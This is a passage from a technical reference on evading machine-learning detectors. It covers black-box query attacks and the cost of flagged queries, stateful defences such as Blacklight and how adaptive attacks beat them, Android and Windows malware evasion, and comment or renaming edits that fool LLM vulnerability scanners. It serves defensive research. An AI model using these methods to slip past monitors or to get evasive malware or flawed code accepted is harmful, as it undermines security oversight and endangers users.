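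An attack is hard to spot when the attacker spreads it across many accounts. Twelve accounts with about seven flags each look much less suspicious than one account with 79, and the operator has to link them to see the attack. One way to do this is to look for similar pictures across accounts, which Debenedetti and colleagues deliberately leave out of their measure of stealth. Eykholt and colleagues don't measure how many flags would make a real operator act, so their "few hundred" is a judgement, though a reasonable one for a single account.

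The same issue arises with language model safeguards. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that took hundreds of thousands of queries and triggered many flags. The attack used accounts that were exempt from bans. The paper recommends that operators monitor batches of queries as well as individual ones.

Some operators have not reacted to probing. Eykholt and colleagues review four documented cases of evasion or tests by security researchers, and in all four the attacker could apparently query the model, or a copy of it, without limit. In one case, researchers sent many emails through a company's spam detector and trained a substitute on the scores it returned. In another, fraudsters fed false pictures to a face recognition app on their own phone and could keep trying without penalty. For these attackers c_flagged was close to zero, and binary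 search would have been the better choice.

### What a flag costs in practice

Nobody outside the platforms knows the real ratio of c_flagged to c₀, because platforms say little about how their filters work. Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of a flagged query at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of an unflagged one, which they call an educated guess. They base it on rules that Facebook and Twitter had published by 2023. Facebook let users add up to 1,000 photos to an album, and Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day, the limit that Salmani and colleagues also use. Three days at that rate is 7,200 posts, or about 1,000 for each of the seven violations that an account might survive.

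Salmani and colleagues' example implies a lower ratio of 240, because an account lasts for either 2,400 posts or 10 violations. If each violation counts as 240 ordinary queries, the two-stage search has the lowest total of the three in the egg-dropping table. At 1,000, the full line search does. The rebuilt HopSkipJump would be worthwhile only at ratios of at least 3,300, which are in the upper part of Debenedetti and colleagues' range.

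Both estimates measure cost in accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks the daily price of fake account verifications on more than 500 platforms. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) reports that the lowest prices are around 8 cents. At that price, the 25 accounts for the original RayS would cost $2.00 and the 12 for the rebuilt version would cost 96 cents, so the rebuilt version would save the attacker about a dollar per picture. The true saving is probably larger, because 8 cents is the lowest price and the attacker also has to set up and run the accounts.

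Flagged queries set attackers back far more when accounts are hard to replace. Someone trying to fool a bank's face check needs a new identity for each account, and a thief with a stolen phone has only that phone, which may lock after a few failed attempts.

Because the ratio varies so much, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report total and flagged queries separately, so readers can apply their own prices. They also propose measuring a defence by the number of flagged queries an attacker has to make before an attack works. By this measure, the commercial filter scores 172 against the original RayS but only 79 against the rebuilt one. The score therefore depends on the attack used, and testing with an older one can make a filter look more than twice as strong as it is. A successful transfer attack that needs no practice on the target would reduce the score to zero.

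An operator can raise the score by lowering the filter's threshold, so that it flags more of the attacker's queries, or can make each flag do more harm to the attacker by closing accounts after fewer flags. Both measures also affect honest users. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of acceptable pictures, someone who uploads 1,000 of them can expect about 10 flags, enough for a 30-day ban under Meta's 2023 rules if nobody corrects the mistakes. An operator who wants to close accounts after a handful of flags therefore needs either a filter that very rarely flags acceptable pictures or people to review its decisions.

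## Defences that watch the queries or distort the answers

An operator who only counts each account's flagged queries can miss an attacker who spreads them across many accounts. A stateful defence instead stores past queries and reacts when new ones resemble them.

### Why a search leaves a trail

An attacker searching for the decision boundary has to upload the same picture hundreds of times with slightly different pixels, because the search works by making a small change and seeing whether the answer changes, and because the finished picture must end up close to the original. Someone uploading holiday pictures seldom does this. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive queries in attacks on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer to each other, in Euclidean distance, than randomly chosen pictures were.

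An attack leaves this trail of similar queries whether or not the classifier flags them. A full line search draws only one flag, but it may first submit up to 1,000 almost identical pictures that the classifier accepts. An attack rebuilt to avoid flags therefore gives a stateful defence more similar queries to detect.

### How the defences are built

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, divide the part that surrounds the classifier into four components:

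- The feature extractor turns each query into a short description, with similar descriptions for similar inputs.
- The query store keeps the descriptions of past queries.
- The similarity test compares each new description with the stored ones.
- The action is what happens after a match, usually a rejected query or a banned account. If there is no match, the classifier answers as usual.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built the first detector of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Its feature extractor, a neural network, turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. They trained the network to give similar lists to a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies. The detector stores these lists separately for each account. When a query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances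 from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the operator bans the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures would trigger the detector.

In their test, Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to produce one adversarial example and triggered 288 detections, so the attacker would have needed nearly 300 accounts. That is one detection every 51 queries, about as fast as a detector that waits for 50 neighbours can work. But each new account can still make about 50 queries before it is detected, and newer attacks need few accounts. SurFree succeeded every time against this detector in tests by Feng and colleagues, using an average of three accounts. The attack by Liu and colleagues would usually need only one, because its median is 36 queries.

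Blacklight is designed for attackers who can get new accounts for almost nothing. It checks each query against a single store covering all accounts and rejects matches instead of banning anyone, which also does less harm to honest users when it makes a mistake. The check has to be fast, so Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the picture into overlapping runs of pixels (3,053 of them for a CIFAR-10 picture) and hashes each run, turning it into a number that would change completely if the run changed at all. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint.

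After rounding, a small change to the picture leaves most runs, and so most of the fingerprint, unchanged. Blacklight rejects any query that shares more than half of its fingerprint with an earlier one. The hashes depend on a secret random value, so an attacker can't calculate fingerprints in advance.

In tests by Li, Shan and colleagues, Blacklight detected most attacks within seven queries, and none of the five attacks they tried succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight clears its record of past queries once a day, but an attacker who stopped at every rejection and waited for the next reset would have needed about three years to succeed with one picture, even using the fastest attack.

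PIHA (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) works the same way but uses a different fingerprint. It blurs the picture, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in small blocks and records how each block compares with its neighbours, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023). A fourth defence, IIoT-SDA, protects a malware classifier.

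| Defence | Description of a query | Compared with | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' detector | Output of a neural network | 50 nearest queries from the same account | Bans the account |
| Blacklight | Hashes of pixel runs | Nearest query from any account | Rejects the query |
| PIHA | Hashes of colour patterns | Nearest query from any account | Rejects the query |
| IIoT-SDA | Output of a neural network | 11 nearest queries from the same account | Rejects the query |

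### Disguising the queries

Chen and colleagues expected attackers to try to disguise their queries, so they devised query blinding and tested their own detector against it. An attacker who wants the label of one picture instead submits a transformed copy, such as a rotated or brightened one, and assumes that the label is the same. Each query gets a different random transformation, so the queries resemble each other less.

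Blinding usually fails because the search depends on small differences. In the earlier example, the classifier flags a picture with two values, a and b, if 3a + 4b is less than 12. The attacker compared two directions by checking points where the sum was 14.6 and 9.0, and used the two different answers to decide which way to turn. A disguise that moves each value up or down by as much as 3 can change the sum by up to 21, so the answers depend more on the disguise than on the direction.

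Disguising queries even slightly can make an attack much less likely to succeed. Li, Shan and colleagues added random noise to HopSkipJump's queries. When they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.0005, about an eighth of the smallest change in pixel value that an image file can store, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. Blacklight still detected every attack that succeeded. Chen and colleagues found that disguising queries more heavily led to more detections, because the answers became less precise and the attack needed more queries.

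Feng and colleagues found that every blinded attack except Square Attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, measured a 96% success rate for a blinded Boundary Attack against Blacklight on pictures of celebrities, where Feng and colleagues had measured 0%. One possible reason is that Feng and colleagues stopped each blinded attack at its first rejection.

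### What rejections reveal

A stateful defence contains a second black-box classifier, which sorts queries into similar and not similar. An attacker can learn roughly where its boundary lies, because the defence rejects queries that are too close to earlier ones and answers those that are far enough away. An attacker using query blinding has to guess how much disguise is enough, but one who uses the rejections can keep queries only just far enough apart to pass, which disrupts the search as little as possible.

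Feng and colleagues adapted six attacks on this principle. They report that success against four stateful defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. The table shows the best of the six attacks in each test:

| Defence | Data | Best unmodified attack | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 29% | 99% |
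| PIHA | ImageNet | 28% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 91% | 100% |

The summary fits Blacklight best. IIoT-SDA was already weak against one ordinary attack, SurFree. Ordinary attacks also beat the fourth defence, Chen and colleagues' detector, at least 98% of the time when the attacker used between 2 and 21 accounts, so no adapted attack was needed.

Most adapted attacks needed fewer than 10,000 queries. Feng and colleagues estimate that, at commercial services' prices, Blacklight or PIHA would typically add less than a dollar to the cost of an attack. The largest added cost, about $18, was for an attacker who sees only labels and wants ImageNet pictures classified under one particular wrong label. Against Blacklight, that attacker succeeded on only half of the pictures.

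Combining defences helped little. With Blacklight and PIHA running together, the adapted attacks succeeded on 63% to 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. An operator could also hide the similarity rule by returning a random label instead of a rejection. But Feng and colleagues point out that anyone who submitted the same picture twice might then get a wrong label.

### Innocent near-copies

A stricter similarity test could also flag harmless queries, since these can resemble each other. A security camera, for instance, may send a classifier hundreds of nearly identical frames.

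A simplified version of a model by Hooda and colleagues shows the problem. Suppose the feature extractor describes each picture with a single number, and the defence rejects a query if its number is within a set distance of an earlier query's number. The differences between the numbers for an attacker's queries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, or 2 if the attacker spaces the queries more widely. For neighbouring video frames, the standard deviation is 4.

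| Limit | Attack queries rejected | Widely spaced attack queries rejected | Video frames rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 95% | 68% | 38% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 95% | 68% |

With a limit of 2, the defence catches 95% of the attack queries and wrongly rejects 38% of the frames. If the attacker doubles the spacing, the operator must raise the limit to 4 to catch 95% again, and the defence then rejects 68% of the frames. The wider spacing also gives the attacker less precise answers.

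Hooda and colleagues prove that, for any given false-positive rate, a defence can catch only a limited share of attack queries. This limit falls as the attacker spreads the queries out, and rises when innocent pictures differ more from each other. In their measurements on Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant rejecting more innocent ones.

When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight's test stricter, its false-positive rate on a large collection of small pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. False positives are much more common on video frames. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that Blacklight wrongly rejected 31.68% of frames from YouTube videos of faces, and PIHA 23.66%. If a service received a million innocent queries a day and 1% of them were such frames, Blacklight in its normal setting would, at these rates,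 reject about 1,980 of the 990,000 other pictures and 3,168 of the 10,000 frames.

### Judging groups of queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by judging groups of queries instead of pairs. Their system, Query Provenance Analysis, links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are very different. Linked queries form a growing group, and the system adds up the similarities of all the group's links.

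Suppose one defence rejects any pair of pictures with a similarity above 0.5, and an adapted attack keeps every pair at 0.3. The attack gets past that defence, but a second defence that adds up the similarities across a group of linked pictures reaches a total of 30 after 100 links. Two similar holiday pictures might score 0.6, so the first defence would reject them, but their total in the second is still only 0.6. When a group's total is unusually high, the second defence uses a neural network to examine the pattern of links. An attack tends to branch out from one picture, move on to the next and branch out again, while video frames form scattered clumps.

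Against this system, Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time on average, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The system wrongly rejected only 0.23% of the video frames. Its weakness is that it takes about 20 queries to detect an attack. On CIFAR-10, two adapted attacks succeeded on 18% and 20% of pictures, because some pictures needed no more than ten queries. Liu and colleagues' attack on commercial services needed a median of 21 to 23 queries, so it might often finish before being detected too.

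The test was partly adaptive, because the adapted attacks could see this system's rejections and respond to them. However, Feng and colleagues had designed those attacks to defeat comparisons between pairs, and Li, Zhang and colleagues did not run an attack designed to keep its groups small or give them a shape that looks harmless. They argue that larger steps between queries would make attacks fail, and they calculate that an attacker who sent about 20 queries a day and waited for each daily reset would need 333 days. The calculation uses an average of 6,721 queries, which a few very slow attacks push up. SurFree needed only 167 queries on CIFAR-10, which would take about eight days at that rate.

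### Using the order of the scores

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's scores to distinguish an attacker's queries from stills sent by a surveillance camera. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the score of the original class tends to drift during the attack. With camera stills, that score mostly fluctuates at random. Their system first groups similar queries using a deliberately loose test. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the system tests statistically whether each score depends on the ones before it.

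Lee and colleagues tested the system on 100 attack sequences of 50 queries each and 300 innocent sequences, including 100 of camera stills. It caught every attack and flagged none of the innocent sequences. Blacklight also caught every attack, but with its ImageNet settings it flagged 96 of the 100 camera sequences. When they tuned Blacklight to avoid flagging the camera sequences, it caught only 41 of the 100 attacks. The new system may do less well on footage that changes steadily, such as a car driving towards the camera, because the scores for such footage could drift too.

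Lee and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against only the first stage, the similarity test. Two of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks got no adversarial examples past it within 50,000 queries. But in the same experiment, these attacks also failed on every CIFAR-10 picture against Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues may therefore have tested a weaker version of the attacks. They did not test an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the scores.

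Lee and colleagues also found a new weakness in Blacklight. Comparing fingerprints gives only a quick approximation of how similar two pictures are, so two pictures can look alike and still have different fingerprints. Such pairs are adversarial examples for the fingerprints, like those that exist for learned similarity scores. They used this weakness to disguise the queries of Boundary Attack, with far less probing of the defence than Feng and colleagues' method requires.

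### Distorting the scores

Services that return scores can also distort them while leaving the label unchanged, a defence that requires no record of past queries. Most score-based attacks follow the margin, which is the original top class's lead over its closest rival. The attacker keeps any change that lowers the margin, and the label changes when the margin falls below zero.

An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), divides the possible margins into intervals. In its simplest version, the reported margin rises within each interval as the true margin falls, so an attacker's progress looks like a setback. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) shows that an attacker can get around this by sometimes searching for higher margins instead of lower ones. A second version of AAA mixes rising and falling stretches, but the same tactic weakens it too.

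Their own defence makes the reported margin jump between two lines. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls on the upper line and rises on the lower one. The exact value of the true margin determines which line applies, and the attacker can't tell which it is.

Suppose the true margins from 0 to 10 form one interval. With the defence's standard shape, the two possible reports are:

| True margin | Report on the upper line | Report on the lower line |
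|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 1.8 |

An attacker starts at a true margin of 8 and sees 8.6. The next change lowers the true margin to 6, which happens to fall on the lower line, so the attacker sees 1.2 and keeps the change. Another change lowers the true margin to 4, but the attacker sees either 5.8 or 1.8. Both look worse than 1.2, so the attacker discards that change. Only a change big enough to leave the interval in one step would look like progress.

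Fu and colleagues tested the defences with Square Attack, which uses scores, and three versions of it that allow for distorted scores. Each attack had 2,500 queries per picture. The table shows how many of 1,000 ImageNet pictures one network, RegNet-Y, still classified correctly:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Most damaging of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Random noise added to the input | 53.8% | 53.8% |
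| AAA, first version | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, second version | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4% | 66.3% |

Dashed Line Defense has therefore been tested against adaptive attacks, but not strong ones. The most damaging one sometimes accepts a step that appears to make the attack less successful, which makes it a poor attack in general. The undefended network kept 61.5% accuracy against it, so the defence added only about five percentage points. A better-designed adaptive attack might do much more damage.

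The defence has no effect on attacks that use only labels, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. At best, it forces an attacker to switch to such an attack. It also gives honest users distorted scores, which matters if they use the scores to judge how confident the classifier is.

### Attacks without a trail

In a transfer attack, the target may receive only one query, the finished adversarial example. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot, by definition, detect such attacks, and the same is true of any defence that looks for related queries. Distorting the target's scores doesn't help either, because the attacker takes scores from the substitute model. Chen and colleagues suggest combining a stateful defence with ensemble adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other models.

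A simple transformation can also work on the first try, which is why Square Attack, the exception among the blinded attacks, succeeded. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it got past Blacklight on 33% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 25% of ImageNet pictures when a random rotation, shift and zoom were added to each query. The successful attacks took two queries on average, which gave Blacklight little to compare.

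Trying several rotations of the same picture leaves a trail of similar queries, but the trail may be too short or too faint to notice. Blacklight's fingerprints depend on exact runs of pixels, which a rotation changes. In query blinding, such a change disrupts the attacker's search for an adversarial example, but here the rotation is the whole attack. Ten random tries were often enough to fool the classifier in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, while Query Provenance Analysis and Lee and colleagues' system don't examine a group of queries until it has about 15.

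## Detectors of malicious and vulnerable software

An antivirus product has to determine whether a file is malicious, preferably before anyone opens it. Some detectors run the file and monitor what it does, while static detectors read it without running it, which is faster and safer. Other static detectors scan source code for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit.

Static detectors examine only how a program is written, but whether it is malicious depends on what it does. The evasions in this section all exploit the fact that an attacker can implement the same behaviour in many ways.

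### One behaviour, many forms

Here is a harmless function, in the language Python, that adds up a list of prices:

```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result = result + p
    return result
```

This one returns the same total for any list of whole numbers:

```
def f(a):
    i = 0
    s = 0
    while i < len(a):
        s = a[i] + s
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

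A detector that looks for the word "prices" finds it only in the first version. A detector that maps how values depend on each other produces a different map for each version, because only the second has a counter. A detector can't solve the problem by converting every program to one standard form, because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

Each class of change disturbs different features:

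- Renaming affects detectors that read names and other text. It leaves the order of steps and the links between functions alone.
- Unused code affects detectors that list or count what a program contains, such as web addresses or requests for permissions.
- Reordering affects detectors that read instructions in sequence.
- Changing which functions call which affects detectors that use the call graph, a map of those calls.

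Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, measured how much the choice of features matters. They tested six models that judge whether two pieces of machine code are versions of the same function, a technique that can help to find known malware. The table shows what share of true matches three of the models recognised before and after two kinds of change:

| Model | What it relies on | Blocks of code moved | Instructions rewritten |
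|---|---|---|---|
| BinShot | Sequence of instructions | 97.2% → 3.6% | 95.3% → 27.1% |
| Genius | Control-flow graph | 95.2% → 90.7% | 94.3% → 56.4% |
| Trex | Approximate traces of execution | 89.7% → 86.1% | 90.5% → 83.1% |

A control-flow graph records which block of code can run after which. Moving the blocks around in the file barely changes the graph, so it had little effect on Genius's performance, which fell much more when the instructions inside the blocks changed. Trex, which comes closest to modelling what the code does, had the smallest drop in performance in both tests.

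### Counting only the Android apps that still work

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi et al., 2026) attacked four research detectors of Android malware. The attack adds components to an app and disguises some existing ones, using the detector's score and at most 40 queries per app. Each detector was tested on 100 malicious apps from 2018 that it had caught before they were modified. Three of the detectors were tested in the same way on apps from 2020 to 2022.

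To check whether the altered apps still worked, they ran 50 of them on a real phone alongside the originals and compared the calls each app made to the operating system with those its original made. All 50 ran without crashing, and 46 (92%) still made the original's calls. Of 50 apps altered by an earlier attack, AdvDroidZero, 42 ran without crashing but only 28 (56%) still made the original's calls.

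Multiplying each attack's success rate by its share of working apps gives an estimate of how often it produces malware that both evades the detector and still functions:

| Detector | Apps from | DroidBreaker, raw | DroidBreaker, working | AdvDroidZero, raw | AdvDroidZero, working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2018 | 94% | 86% | 84% | 47% |
| SecSVM | 2018 | 96% | 88% | 89% | 50% |
| APIGraph | 2018 | 95% | 87% | 70% | 39% |
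| MaMaDroid | 2018 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 52% |
| Drebin | 2020–2022 | 96% | 88% | 31% | 17% |
| SecSVM | 2020–2022 | 95% | 87% | 33% | 18% |
| APIGraph | 2020–2022 | 85% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

(The paper's own corrected figures for AdvDroidZero are one point higher in most rows.)

Without the correction, AdvDroidZero appears to evade Drebin on 84% of the 2018 apps, 10 points behind DroidBreaker. The correction widens the gap to 39 points. Nearly half of AdvDroidZero's apparent successes were probably apps that no longer did what the attacker wanted.

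The correction is rough. With only 50 apps tested, AdvDroidZero's true share of working apps could plausibly be from 42% to 69%. The calculation also applies one average to every detector and assumes that apps that evade detection are no more likely to be broken than the rest. If heavier alterations make an app more likely both to evade detection and to break, the corrected rates are still too high.

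Scano and colleagues found similar problems in the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, even though the code it adds is never meant to run. The attack's original software built only 4 of 100 altered apps meant to evade Drebin, and none of the four ran properly. After two repairs it could build every app, and 32 of 50 still made the same calls as the unaltered versions.

APIGraph, which considers the meaning of an app's calls to the system, was the hardest to evade on the newer collection of apps. DroidBreaker still evaded it 66% of the time within 10 queries and 85% within 40. SecSVM, a version of Drebin designed to resist evasion, did no better than Drebin. All three detectors caught only 75% to 77% of the malware in the newer collection even when it was unaltered.

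### Windows programs and their call graphs

*PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack on Windows malware detectors that changes a program's call graph. It adds functions that run but have no effect, guided by the detector's score. The targets were again research models. The table gives the results for the attack's simplest search method, with each classifier set to flag 1% of harmless files:

| Classifier | What it reads | Programs attacked | Evaded | Evasions that still worked | Working evasions |
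|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 3,662 | 98% | 87% | 86% |
| MalGraph | Control flow and call graph | 3,234 | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| SAFE+GNN | Call graph and the code of each function | 1,000 | 85% | 97% | 82% |

The last column uses the same multiplication as for the Android apps. Here the share that still worked comes only from programs that had evaded the classifier, about 300 for each, so it is a better basis for the correction. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so the researchers ran each original twice and used the differences between those runs to set how much the altered version could differ.

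SAFE+GNN resisted the attack best at this setting. It also slowed the attack to about 9 evasions an hour, compared with 245 for MalConv. But the attack succeeded 97% of the time when SAFE+GNN was set to flag only 0.1% of harmless files. An antivirus company that wants few false alarms may have to accept a success rate closer to 97%.

An earlier attack, MalGuise, rearranges the control flow inside functions without adding new functions. It evaded MalGraph 82% of the time but SAFE+GNN less than 2% of the time. SAFE+GNN is still vulnerable to added functions, because it averages its descriptions of all the functions in a program. As a simplified example, if a program has two functions with suspicion scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.55. Adding a third function that scores 0.1 lowers the average to 0.4, although the suspicious function is still there.

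### Language models that look for vulnerabilities

Many software projects check every proposed change automatically, and some now use language models to do it. The attacker here wants a project to accept flawed code. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) gave six models 5,000 vulnerable functions written in C or C++. They then edited the functions that each model had caught, either renaming a variable or adding a comment, a branch that never runs, or one of two kinds of text that the compiler discards.

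The wording inside these edits affected how often they succeeded. Sun and colleagues optimised it once on a separate open model and reused it for every function, so each edit needed only one query to the target. Against one target, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, optimised comments succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 13% for comments of random text.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught | Of these, evaded by at least one edit | Harmless functions flagged |
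|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 44.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 87.0% | 36.2% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.0% | 87.7% | – |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 99.4% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 99.7% | 16.8% |

GPT-5-mini was clearly the hardest to evade, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless functions. If an attacker can pick the best of the five edits, it catches only 41% of the vulnerable functions, so it flags harmless functions more often than attacked vulnerable ones.

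All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The researchers wrote their own prompt for the models and did not test a finished scanning product. They confirmed that the edits kept the syntax valid, and they compiled a sample of 1,434 functions but did not run them. Running the code matters less here than it did for the Android apps, because a comment cannot change what a program does. Renaming stopped 9% of the sample from compiling, and the study counted those cases as failed attacks.

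Odd strings in comments and variable names might also catch a human reviewer's eye. *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used only rewrites that an ordinary programmer might produce, such as swapping the two kinds of loop in the Python example. These rewrites had evasion rates of up to 53% against vulnerability detectors that use graphs of the code, and developers in a user study thought the rewritten code looked natural.

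Training a model specifically for security work can make it easier to evade. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) tested how well two models with the same architecture recognised malicious scripts in PowerShell, a Windows command language. One was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which is specialised for security, and the other was a general-purpose Llama model. The specialised model was better at ordinary classification but missed some scripts after their commands were reworded. Llama missed none of the same scripts. Fetterman concludes that the specialised model had learned to rely on the usual spelling of certain commands. Testing it on more scripts like those in its training data would not have revealed the problem.

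### Antivirus products with several layers

An antivirus product may still catch a file that evades one of its classifiers. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how Windows Defender passes files through successive tiers of automated checks and machine-learning models to reach a verdict.

*PhantomCall* scanned 5,029 altered files with four antivirus engines. Three commercial products each missed between 14% and 18% of them, while ClamAV, which matches files against known patterns, missed 74%. The paper attributes the gap to the commercial products' extra layers of detection. That is plausible, since the attack leaves most of the original file intact for other checks to find, but the products also differ in the patterns they include. The attack was not tuned against any of the four engines, so a targeted one might evade them more often. But the scans covered only files at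 rest, and a product that also monitors running programs could still stop a missed file when it runs.

Scano and colleagues attacked deployed scanners through VirusTotal, a service that checks each file with about 70 scanners, with a limit of 10 queries per app. The average share of scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%, or from about 19 scanners to 9. Signing the apps with a new certificate, without changing their code, had already lowered it to 22%. Nine detections would be a strong warning to anyone who checked all the scanners, but most phones have no more than one.

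A miss rate of one in six is far lower than the research classifiers' rates. It may still be too high if an attacker can prepare many altered files and needs only one to get through, especially if they can first test the files on their own copy of the product.

### Running the program

The most direct way to detect disguised malware is to run the program and watch it, because renaming variables and adding unused functions don't change what it does. But some malware recognises that it is in a test environment and does nothing malicious there, which is partly why Scano and colleagues used a real phone. Other malware acts only after a particular event, which a short test may never trigger.

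Running every file also takes time. *PhantomCall* cites a figure of more than 450,000 new malicious files a day. If each took four minutes, the time Scano and colleagues gave each pair of apps, testing them all would keep 1,250 machines busy around the clock, and testing harmless files would require more. A large antivirus company could afford that, but users would still have to wait for a verdict on each new file.

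Attackers can also disguise behaviour by making the malware do many harmless things alongside the harmful ones. They can then fool a classifier that weighs the two against each other in the same way as one that analyses code.

### Features that can only add suspicion

Many of these evasions work by adding something that looks harmless. They would fail against a monotonic classifier, in which additions can never lower the suspicion score f. Formally, if every feature of a program x′ is at least as large as the same feature of a program x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

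The two-word spam filter from the start of this reference is not monotonic, because each "meeting" subtracts 1.5. Without that penalty, a message with two mentions of "prize" always scores 4, and the filter flags it however many times the spammer adds "meeting". But it would also flag legitimate minutes of a meeting about a school prize. For malware, enforcing monotonicity cut one classifier's detection rate over time by 13%, according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019).

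The features must also be ones that an attacker can increase but not decrease. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that the proportion of a file's bytes with a certain value does not qualify. If 20 bytes out of 100 have a suspicious value, adding 100 bytes with other values lowers the proportion from 20% to 10%, while the count stays at 20.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to avoid the loss of accuracy. Their detector, MalSets, is free to learn how to describe each feature of a program. It then keeps the largest values across all the features and combines them so that adding a feature can never lower the score. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.2 and 0.9, adding a function that scores 0.1 lowers the average but leaves the maximum at 0.9. They report that existing attacks never evaded monotonic detectors, and that MalSets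 keeps this protection while matching the best detectors on ordinary malware.

The guarantee covers only additions, but DroidBreaker also disguises web addresses and system calls already in the app, which can make a suspicious feature disappear.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to logs of a running program's activity. Each new line in the log can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it, so an attacker gains nothing by adding harmless-looking activity. In a 2019 blog post, Microsoft described using monotonic classifiers in its antivirus product alongside ordinary ones, which can still take into account signs that a program is harmless.

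### Training on altered samples

Developers can also train a detector on examples of the attack. *PhantomCall* gave each classifier further training on 300 altered malicious programs and 300 harmless ones, then attacked it again. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 26% against SAFE+GNN, but only from 97% to 83% against MalGraph and from almost 100% to 81% against MalConv.

Another defence is to use simple rules that look for traces of the attack. One rule caught every altered program but also flagged 9.5% of harmless ones. A narrower rule flagged 99.9% of altered programs and only 0.1% of harmless ones, but a small change to the attack cut its detection rate to 10.5%.

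Before the model reads source code, a defender can delete comments and other text that the compiler ignores. In tests by Sun and colleagues, this stopped three of the five edits completely but had no effect on renaming or on branches that never run. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of all five edits, then optimised new wording against the retrained model. Comments then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 42%, but renaming succeeded 90% of the time, up from 43%. The retrained model also caught 25% of unaltered vulnerabilities, down from 31%.

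## Detectors of AI-generated images and text

An analyst can often recognise malware by running it and seeing what it does. Generated images and text have no equivalent test, because a generated picture may show exactly what a photograph would, and a generated essay may read just like a student's. A detector has to rely on pixel patterns or word choices that most people neither notice nor care about, so an evader can change them freely. People also change them without meaning to evade detection, by saving a picture in another format or asking a program to tidy up a paragraph.

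### Traces in the pixels

A program that recognises cows should still recognise one in a compressed photograph, because the cow is still visible. A detector of AI-generated images relies on much subtler differences between the traces that cameras and image generators leave in the pixels. Many of these differences are in the finest detail, which JPEG compression discards. Resizing can also erase them by blending neighbouring pixels.

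A detector can also fail because of its training data. If the real pictures in a training set are compressed and the generated ones are not, a detector can score well just by detecting compression. It will then flag uncompressed photographs and miss generated pictures that someone has saved as JPEGs.

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, separate these two failures by measuring how a transformation moves a detector's score. The score C(x) runs from 0 for "real" to 1 for "generated". If T(x) is the transformed picture, the score shift is:

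Δ = C(T(x)) − C(x)

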